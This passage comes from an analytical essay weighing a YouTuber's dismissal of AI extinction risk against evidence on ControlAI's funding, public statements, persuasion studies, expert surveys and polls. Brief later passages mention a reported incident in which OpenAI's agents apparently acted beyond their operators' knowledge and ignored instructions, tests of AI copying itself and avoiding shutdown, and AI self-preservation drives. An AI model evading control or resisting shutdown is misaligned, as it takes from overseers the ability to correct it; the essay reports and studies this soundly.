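In his late 2025 video, Brown labeled three industry stories that he thought science channels were repeating. "Inevitability" is the idea that nobody can stop or regulate AI. "Exceptionalism" is the idea that AI is unlike any earlier technology, which he answers with the comparison to nuclear physics. "Lethality" is the extinction claim. He spent two and a half minutes on lethality and almost six on where the stories come from.

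The labels are more consistent than they first seem. If AI is ordinary software, ordinary laws on fraud and dangerous products already cover it, as they covered Volkswagen. If companies can be stopped, those laws are worth enforcing.

His main suspect was ControlAI, a nonprofit that campaigns on extinction risk. It had sponsored some of the videos and had approached Brown about working together. He looked into the organization, and in a separate video about SciShow he said it seemed to be "acting as a propaganda arm of the AI industry", as quoted by fromjason.xyz.

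ControlAI did pay for the SciShow episode "We've Lost Control of AI", which drew 1.8 million views, and reports 14 collaborations with video makers, some paid and some free. It names SciShow's host, Hank Green, and the channel Rational Animations as examples, but not Brown's other two targets, Kurzgesagt and Kyle Hill. ControlAI has an obvious reason to pay to reach other channels' audiences, since all the videos on its own YouTube channel got just over 8,000 views in 2025 and early 2026. fromjason.xyz objects that ControlAI financed the whole episode instead of buying a break in a video SciShow would have made anyway, a reasonable complaint about a science channel. Green told The Philadelphia Inquirer that he wants his viewers to hear a variety of views. He is himself inclined to think that "it's silly to think AI would kill us".

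ControlAI's funders are harder to identify. *About Us* describes ControlAI as a nonprofit company in Britain and a 501(c)(4) in the United States, a type of organization that may lobby freely and doesn't have to publish its donors. The page lists no funders. According to the German parliament's lobby register (Bundestag, 2026), the American branch received €110,001 to €120,000 in donations between February and December 2025, all or nearly all of it from a donor called Secure Future Research, with no conditions attached. It is unclear who is behind that donor. The sum would cover only a small part of the pay of ControlAI's staff, who numbered between 9 and 15, so most of its income probably goes to the British company.

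The complaint that ControlAI's funding is opaque is justified. There is also a general reason to ask about funding, since the safety movement's most influential donors, the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and the early Skype employee Jaan Tallinn, were early investors in Anthropic. That doesn't show that either man, or any AI company, gave money to ControlAI.

ControlAI's stated goals fit badly with Brown's theory. It seeks an international ban on developing superintelligence, which several of the largest AI companies are openly trying to build. Miotti and colleagues accept that a ban would mean "significantly slowing down improvements in general-purpose AI". They put their chance of success at about 10% with a budget of $50 million a year. ControlAI's American director is Connor Leahy, who gave the example of the robot that fetches coffee. The group also helped draft an amendment to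 a British cybersecurity bill that would create a legal version of Brown's off button, by letting a minister order the shutdown of data centers or AI systems in an emergency.

ControlAI also disagrees with the inevitability story as firmly as Brown does, since nobody campaigns for a ban on something that can't be stopped.

lgonza, in *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach*, compared its access to the British government with the industry's. From late 2024 to the end of 2025, ministers held at least 530 documented meetings about AI with companies and other supporters of the technology, and about one with ControlAI. The comparison flatters the campaign a little, because ControlAI concentrates on ordinary members of Parliament, whose meetings aren't published. Its author also belongs to a group that works with ControlAI. But an industry with that much access has little need of a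 propaganda arm that asks for its main project to be banned.

A more careful version of Brown's suspicion is that companies could benefit from the campaign without paying for it. fromjason.xyz argues that licenses for AI would wipe out the freely available models that compete with OpenAI and Anthropic. Strict rules often do favor large firms that can afford lawyers. The text that ControlAI asks British lawmakers to sign is much milder than ControlAI's own goal. It calls for "binding regulation on the most powerful AI systems", which an established company could accept far more easily than a ban. By July 2026 more than 125 lawmakers supported the campaign. Luciana Berger, the member of the House of Lords who leads it, told Ahmed that success would include both serious investment in British AI and official recognition of superintelligence as a security threat. If Parliament acts on the milder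 text alone, the result may suit the companies well.

### Who signed which statement

Brown complained that SciShow presented the Statement on AI Risk, which company bosses had signed, and ignored the Global Call for AI Red Lines, which Nobel laureates had signed. The first, from May 2023, is a single 22-word sentence that ranks the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority. The second, from September 2025, asks governments to agree by the end of 2026 on things that AI must never do.

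He is right about the bosses. Altman, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind signed the first statement but not the second. Some company staff did sign the second, including Wojciech Zaremba, a co-founder of OpenAI.

Brown's list of laureates is less convincing. He names 11 Nobel laureates who signed only the Red Lines call, among them the biochemist Jennifer Doudna, the economists Daron Acemoglu and Joseph Stiglitz, and the physicist John Hopfield, and one, Geoffrey Hinton, who also signed the extinction statement. He leaves out Hassabis, who shared the 2024 chemistry prize and signed the extinction statement too, which brings its total to two laureates. fromjason.xyz goes further and wrongly denies that several laureates signed it. Brown also lists four "heads of state (& the UN)" who signed only the Red Lines call, but only the former Irish president Mary Robinson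 was ever a head of state.

Some of these people may never have been asked to sign the 2023 statement, so not signing it doesn't mean they reject it either. Hopfield, like Marcus, signed the open letter of March 2023, which included the question of whether humanity should risk losing control of its civilization. In October 2025, Robinson signed a call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be built safely. Their signatures on the Red Lines call are therefore poor evidence that they dismiss the risk of extinction.

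The Red Lines call and the 2023 statement are also closer than Brown suggests. The first danger on the call's list is engineered pandemics, which could kill enormous numbers of people, and the call warns that people may find it increasingly difficult to keep meaningful control of AI. According to fromjason.xyz, Green blurred the difference further in the episode by reading out the 2023 statement almost word for word but leaving out "extinction". This was ControlAI's most prominent sponsored episode, and ControlAI itself complains that AI companies avoid the word.

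### Motive and truth

If every executive who signed the 2023 statement did it for publicity, they would have signed whether or not the danger was real, so their signatures would be evidence of neither danger nor safety. A viewer who discounts the executives should return to what she believed before she heard from them, and look at the arguments and at what people with less to gain say.

Some of these warnings come from people who aren't promoting AI companies. Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the risks. Yudkowsky and Soares have a book to sell, but they want the companies to stop. The warning from Altman that the senator asked about dates from early 2015, months before he co-founded OpenAI and years before it had anything to sell. He may have found the warning useful since then, but he can't have invented it to advertise ChatGPT.

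Brown's best work also shows that companies can hype AI without warning of extinction. Cognition did so when it exaggerated what Devin had done, as did most of the other companies whose claims he debunked. A founder can overstate what his product does today and sincerely fear what its successors might do. Both may even come from a belief that the technology is advancing very fast.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee who co-wrote AI 2027, denied to The Philadelphia Inquirer that safety advocates raise the alarm to help the companies. But he sees "a real risk" that many advocates are too cozy with the companies and too reluctant to propose anything that would hurt them, a criticism Brown did not make.

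### Whether one worry crowds out another

Brown's last complaint is that extinction stories distract people from present harms. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested this claim in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, which reports three experiments with 10,800 people. They recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June.

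Hoes and Gilardi assigned the participants to four groups. One read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to human existence. A second read about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, a third read about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. They had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* to keep the style consistent. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing each kind of outcome. In the later studies, they also rated how likely each was within ten years and how large its impact would be.

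The extinction headlines raised people's rating of AI's capacity to cause such a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and by 0.25 in the third. The rating of AI's capacity to cause immediate harms also rose, by 0.18 in the first study and by 0.12 in the third, although the increase in the third was not significant after correction for the many hypotheses tested. If the headlines had distracted people from immediate harms, that rating should have fallen.

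One result was in line with Brown's claim, though it just missed significance after the same correction. In the second study, people who had read the extinction headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. In the third study, which was larger and partly meant to repeat the earlier ones, they rated it 0.11 points higher, a difference that could easily have been chance. In every group, participants thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones.

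Hoes had no obvious wish to vindicate people who warn about extinction. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* quotes her post announcing the results, in which she called their concerns "sci-fi doom".

Participants in the experiments read five headlines once and answered immediately, so the results can't show what months of videos would do. They also rated the impact of existential risks about the same as that of immediate ones, which is strange if they were picturing everyone's death. Most importantly, the ratings don't show how people would divide limited time. Someone can rate both dangers 9 out of 10, but a lawmaker with one free hour has to choose between them. Hoes says in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios* that discussion of long-term risks isn't "automatically" at the expense of present ones, which leaves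 room for cases where it is.

ControlAI, for example, campaigned in 2024 against deepfakes, which are realistic fake images and recordings of people. It has since dropped every issue except extinction, and its leaders write that if staff spend time pushing "job loss" or "AI ethics", they "consider this a failure". They think a vague dislike of AI would produce weak laws. The strategy is defensible, but it is exactly what Brown objects to, because ControlAI briefs lawmakers on extinction rather than facial recognition. Alex Hanna, a sociologist and critic of the AI industry, made a similar complaint on Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000 in May 2026 about an event with Senator Bernie Sanders. She said Sanders mentioned data centers and labor in passing, then spent most of his time on doom.

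Campaigners on the two issues also cooperate. *One year of PauseAI UK* describes a march that a group seeking a pause in AI development organized with Pull the Plug, which campaigns against existing harms. The two groups turned out in equal numbers. Nobody seems to have measured which pattern is more common among politicians, or whether the time they spend on extinction would otherwise go to present harms or to something unrelated to AI.

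A later study gives Brown more support, though not for the claim about distraction. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and concluded that warnings about jobs, relationships and mental health raise concern about AI, while campaigns built on extinction have not produced lasting political pressure. Two of the researchers work for the Seismic Foundation, a group of marketing specialists who want the public to take AI safety seriously, so they had reason to hope that the extinction message worked. Brown called extinction narratives "counterproductive", but on this evidence they are only ineffective with most people, so they are unlikely to be distracting many of them.

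## What is known about the effect on viewers

Nobody appears to have measured how Internet of Bugs, ThePrimeagen or similar channels affect their viewers' beliefs about AI risk. Such a study would not be hard to run. Researchers could randomly assign people to watch Brown's October 2025 video or one on an unrelated subject, ask them how capable they expect AI to become and how dangerous it would then be, and ask again a month later. The existing evidence is indirect and comes from audience figures, studies of other material, surveys of experts and programmers, and opinion polls. None of it can show that these channels made anyone stop worrying about extinction.

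### How many people watched

By November 5, 2025, Brown's channel, Internet of Bugs, had about 86,000 subscribers, and his video on extinction had about 36,000 views and 2,830 likes. His Devin video had 15 times as many views, though it had been up for 19 months. Many people who know Brown for exposing a false advertisement may never have heard his opinion on extinction.

Videos that warn about AI have reached far more people. The figures for them come from The Philadelphia Inquirer.

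| Video | Views | Counted |
|---|---|---|
| Brown, on why AI will not doom us | 36,000 | November 2025 |
| Brown, on Devin | 540,000 | November 2025 |
| Another YouTuber's video, paid for by ControlAI | 1.6 million | April 2026 |
| SciShow, "We've Lost Control of AI" | 1.8 million | April 2026 |
| Trailer for *The AI Doc*, a documentary on the threat from superhuman AI | 5.8 million | April 2026 |
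| Species (Drew Spartz), on a chatbot and "murder" | 10 million | April 2026 |

The comparison is unfair to Brown, whose October video had been out for only a little over three weeks. But even if its audience grew tenfold, it would be a fifth the size of SciShow's. Warnings also receive more funding. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, has paid for 30 video and media projects and says it plans to spend $100,000 a month on them.

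Views count clicks, so they are a poor measure of persuasion. Spartz's video took off only after he changed its title, which can't have made the video itself more convincing. People also tend to click on what they already believe, and YouTube recommends videos like the ones they have watched before, so Brown's 2,830 likes probably came mostly from viewers who already agreed with him.

Written warnings vary in reach just as much. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, and his post saying that it and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives" had more than 100 million views within days. Jan Leike's similar post on leaving OpenAI in May 2024 had 6.1 million. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, suggests that hostility to data centers had prepared the public for Coxon. He also describes "availability cascades", in which a claim seems more plausible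 each time people meet it, whether or not it is true. So neither Coxon's huge audience nor Brown's small one is evidence of whether their warnings were right.

### What a single exposure can do

The closest thing to a measurement of this effect comes from people who went to hear a warning about AI risk. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) surveyed the audience of a talk and two-sided conversation at Harvard. Their median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe if companies develop advanced AI unimpeded rose from 50% to 70%. Afterwards, 96% agreed that the risk should be a global priority. The people who had known least about the subject changed their estimates most.

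The audience's starting estimate of 50% suggests that it was already worried. Surveying the same audience before and after also can't distinguish a lasting change of mind from the mood of the evening. By contrast, the extinction headlines in Hoes and Gilardi's experiments raised people's ratings only slightly.

The finding about familiarity may matter more for YouTube. Many of Brown's viewers probably know a lot about software and little about the arguments for extinction risk. If they resemble the newcomers at Harvard, a confident speaker could change their views a good deal, perhaps towards complacency as easily as towards alarm. But nobody has tested a reassuring talk in the same way, or the effect of watching one host every week for two years, as people usually do when they follow a channel.

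### Skeptics and worriers who argued for eight weeks

Brown connects doubt about AI capability with calm about extinction. If viewers make the same connection, a channel that leads them to doubt AI's capability might also make them less worried about extinction. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, examined disagreements about AI risk in April and May 2023. Rosenberg's *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (*Risk Analysis*, 2025) came out of this work.

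The institute recruited 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 who weren't. The worried group were specialists recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and by people in the effective altruism movement, which tries to work out how to do the most good. Nine of the skeptics were superforecasters, people with exceptional records of predicting events. For eight weeks the two groups read, debated and made forecasts, including the chance that by 2100 AI would cause human extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovers. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project.

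The median worried participant went from 25% to 20%, and the median skeptic went from 0.10% to 0.12%. Each side could summarize the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain why they stayed far apart.

The participants also looked for questions that would be settled by 2030 and might change their minds. One of the best was whether a testing group such as METR would find that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. They expected the answer to narrow the gap between the two sides by only about 5%, from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5. So most of the disagreement was not about what AI would be able to do in the next few years, which is the subject programmers on YouTube know best.

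Longer-term expectations mattered more. The two sides disagreed about how long AI would take to far surpass people, how often it would develop dangerous goals, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. Over the next thousand years, and counting other disasters such as a huge fall in population, the skeptics' median estimate of the risk was 30% and the worried group's was 40%. Much of the skeptics' calm about this century therefore seems to have come from expecting slow change, although the broader definition of disaster must also have brought the estimates closer.

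In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 specialists and superforecasters about many possible dangers, and events have since tested some of their forecasts. According to the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7% to the progress AI went on to make on four tests, and specialists had given 24.6%. Superforecasters had given a 2.3% probability to an AI gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025, and specialists 8.6%.

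The institute found almost no correlation between a person's accuracy on short-term questions and their estimates of long-term risk. This is a reason not to treat the short-term record of either the superforecasters or the other camp as proof about extinction by 2100. But the accuracy scores covered 38 questions, including some on renewable energy and weapons, so someone could be badly wrong about AI and still score well. The result therefore doesn't show whether the people who doubted AI progress were the ones who dismissed the danger.

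The institute now surveys the same panel of experts and superforecasters repeatedly. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), it reported that both groups had raised their expectations of AI's impact over nine months. In the next round, described in *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, it asked about a catastrophe directly caused by AI that kills more than 10% of the world's population. These surveys could show whether people who come to expect more from AI also come to fear it more.

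### What 111 experts believed

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, asked 111 people with machine learning experience, most of them academics, to rate their agreement with nine statements, several of which could have come from Brown's video. Of the respondents, 42% agreed that AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about, 43% that people generally overstate catastrophic risks, and 35% that "we can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly".

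Field found that the answers formed two clusters. People who thought of AI as a controllable tool tended to believe it could be switched off, to consider the risks overstated and to want AGI sooner. People who thought of it as an uncontrollable agent expected advanced systems to develop a drive to preserve themselves, and wanted researchers to take the risk of catastrophe seriously. Agreement that AGI is too far away to worry about also correlated strongly with other beliefs, partly because the statement combines a forecast with a judgment about whether to worry.

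The survey also found that only 27% of respondents agreed that existing methods can produce AGI, but 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. At least half of the respondents must therefore have agreed with the second statement but not the first. Brown's doubts about scaling are common among experts, but experts who share them usually don't share his conclusion about risk.

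Field suspects that unfamiliarity causes some of the skepticism. Among participants who knew about scalable oversight, the study of how to supervise AI systems more capable than their supervisors, 15% thought people could just turn an AI off, compared with 41% of the others. But the causation may run the other way, because people who are already worried have more reason to read about safety. Field also randomly assigned participants one of four short readings, three of them warnings about technology, and found no significant change in their views. Only 87 people continued past that point, so the test could have missed a modest effect.

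About one in ten of those invited replied, and people interested in AI safety may have been more likely to reply. The main difficulty is that a correlation doesn't show which belief came first, even in a perfect sample. A programmer might watch agents fail, conclude that AGI is distant and stop worrying. Another might find talk of extinction absurd and then look for evidence that AI is weak. Brown admitted something close to this when he wrote that the 70-year forecast validated his existing biases. A third might hold both beliefs because he distrusts technology companies, or because he thinks the world usually changes slowly, as many of the institute's skeptics did. A video that changed the first programmer's view of agents might also change his view of extinction, but it would have little effect on what the other two think about extinction.

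### What programmers think of the tools

Programmers are the natural audience for these channels, and 61% of the developers in the 2025 survey by Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, used YouTube as a community platform. Stack Overflow's *Developers remain willing but reluctant to use AI* (2025) reported that 80% used AI tools but that trust in the tools' accuracy had fallen from 40% to 29%. Waters (2026), in *Stack Overflow Survey*, gives 33% for trust and 46% for distrust. His trust figure probably differs because he counted a different set of respondents.

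Two thirds of the developers said they were spending more time fixing AI code that was almost right. That experience could explain the decline in their opinion of AI even if they had never watched the skeptical channels.

Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026) reports that 73% of people who used coding assistants or agents used them every day. They mostly used AI to write code in areas they knew well (67%) and to debug (61%). Only 20% used it to deploy or run live systems. The survey's main page (Stack Overflow, 2026) reports that 62% viewed AI tools favorably, little changed from 60% the year before, but that trust jumped from 31% to 87%.

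That jump comes mostly from new answer options. Nearly half of respondents (48%) chose "I trust it when I can easily verify the output", which someone who distrusted AI in 2025 could also have chosen. Only 7% trusted AI for many tasks including important decisions, and 12% did not trust it for most work. These answers fit Brown and Willison's shared advice to use the tools and check the results.

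Our World in Data's *Share of professional software developers using AI tools* (2026) notes that Stack Overflow's survey respondents are not a random sample, since they are recruited mainly through its own site, blog and email list. Programmers who now ask a chatbot instead of visiting Stack Overflow are less likely to see the invitation, so the survey may understate enthusiasm for AI. A separate survey of 5,463 developers, Devographics' *State of Devs 2026* (2026), ran from July to September and found opinion more divided, with about half positive about AI and about four in ten negative.

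Developers can be negative about AI because it writes bad code, might take their jobs or might kill them. Neither survey's headline question distinguishes these reasons, so the answers can't show whether programmers who distrust AI tools worry less about extinction.

### The public before and after the summer

The American public does not seem to have become calmer about AI. In a poll of 3,008 registered voters between May 29 and June 3, 2026, 27% thought it likely that AI would cause human extinction (Jain, 2026, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*). Only 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues. Later in June, the Pew Research Center found that 52% of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI and 71% expected it to reduce the number of jobs, up from 64% two years earlier (TechSpot, *Pew survey*).

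Bentley University and Gallup found the same trend. Nearly four in ten adults thought AI did more harm than good, up from 31% the year before, according to Semafor's *Americans see AI more negatively, poll finds*. For most of the tasks Gallup (2026) asked about, fewer people than before thought AI did better than a person. So Americans became both less impressed by AI and more hostile to it, whereas one would expect them to become less hostile if doubting AI's abilities generally made people less afraid of it. However, the harms they had in mind may have been lost jobs and bad advice.

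These polls were taken before the Hugging Face break-in became public in July. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* (2026) reports an August survey in which half of Americans were worried about AI and 59% wanted strict regulation. The share who were angry rose from 19% in late 2024 to 30%. Those figures are nearly two years apart, so nobody can tell how much of the anger came from the incident. No published poll seems to have repeated the extinction question since July.

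National polls couldn't detect Brown's influence. Even if all 36,000 of those early views had come from different American voters, a poll of 3,008 people would have included, on average, fewer than one of them.

### One person who changed their mind

After the break-in, a member of the Effective Altruism Forum posted *The swarm has made me feel AI risk in my bones*. The writer had read about AI risk for years and worked for an AI safety organization, but had never quite believed that extinction or a serious loss of control could plausibly happen soon. While helping to make a video about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the writer had found the book increasingly silly and laughed at the idea that an AI in a laboratory test would decide to smuggle itself out.

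The writer already thought the latest models were very capable. The incident mainly changed the writer's view of control. It seemed to the writer that models would ignore instructions when pushed hard towards a goal, and that OpenAI had not known what its own agents were doing. In the earlier formula, the writer's estimate rose most for the chance of catastrophe if very capable AI exists. The writer also came to think society might have less time to react.

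Brown's critics might expect his viewers to change their minds in nearly the opposite way, with impressive benchmark scores persuading someone who thought AI was weak. The example also shows that a vivid event can persuade someone when years of reading did not. The writer admits to judging these questions largely by gut feeling, and OpenAI's models had apparently not smuggled themselves out. A viewer of Internet of Bugs who has never read about AI safety might have drawn Ptacek's conclusion instead, that OpenAI had built a bad enclosure. People who drew that conclusion had much less reason to write a post about it.
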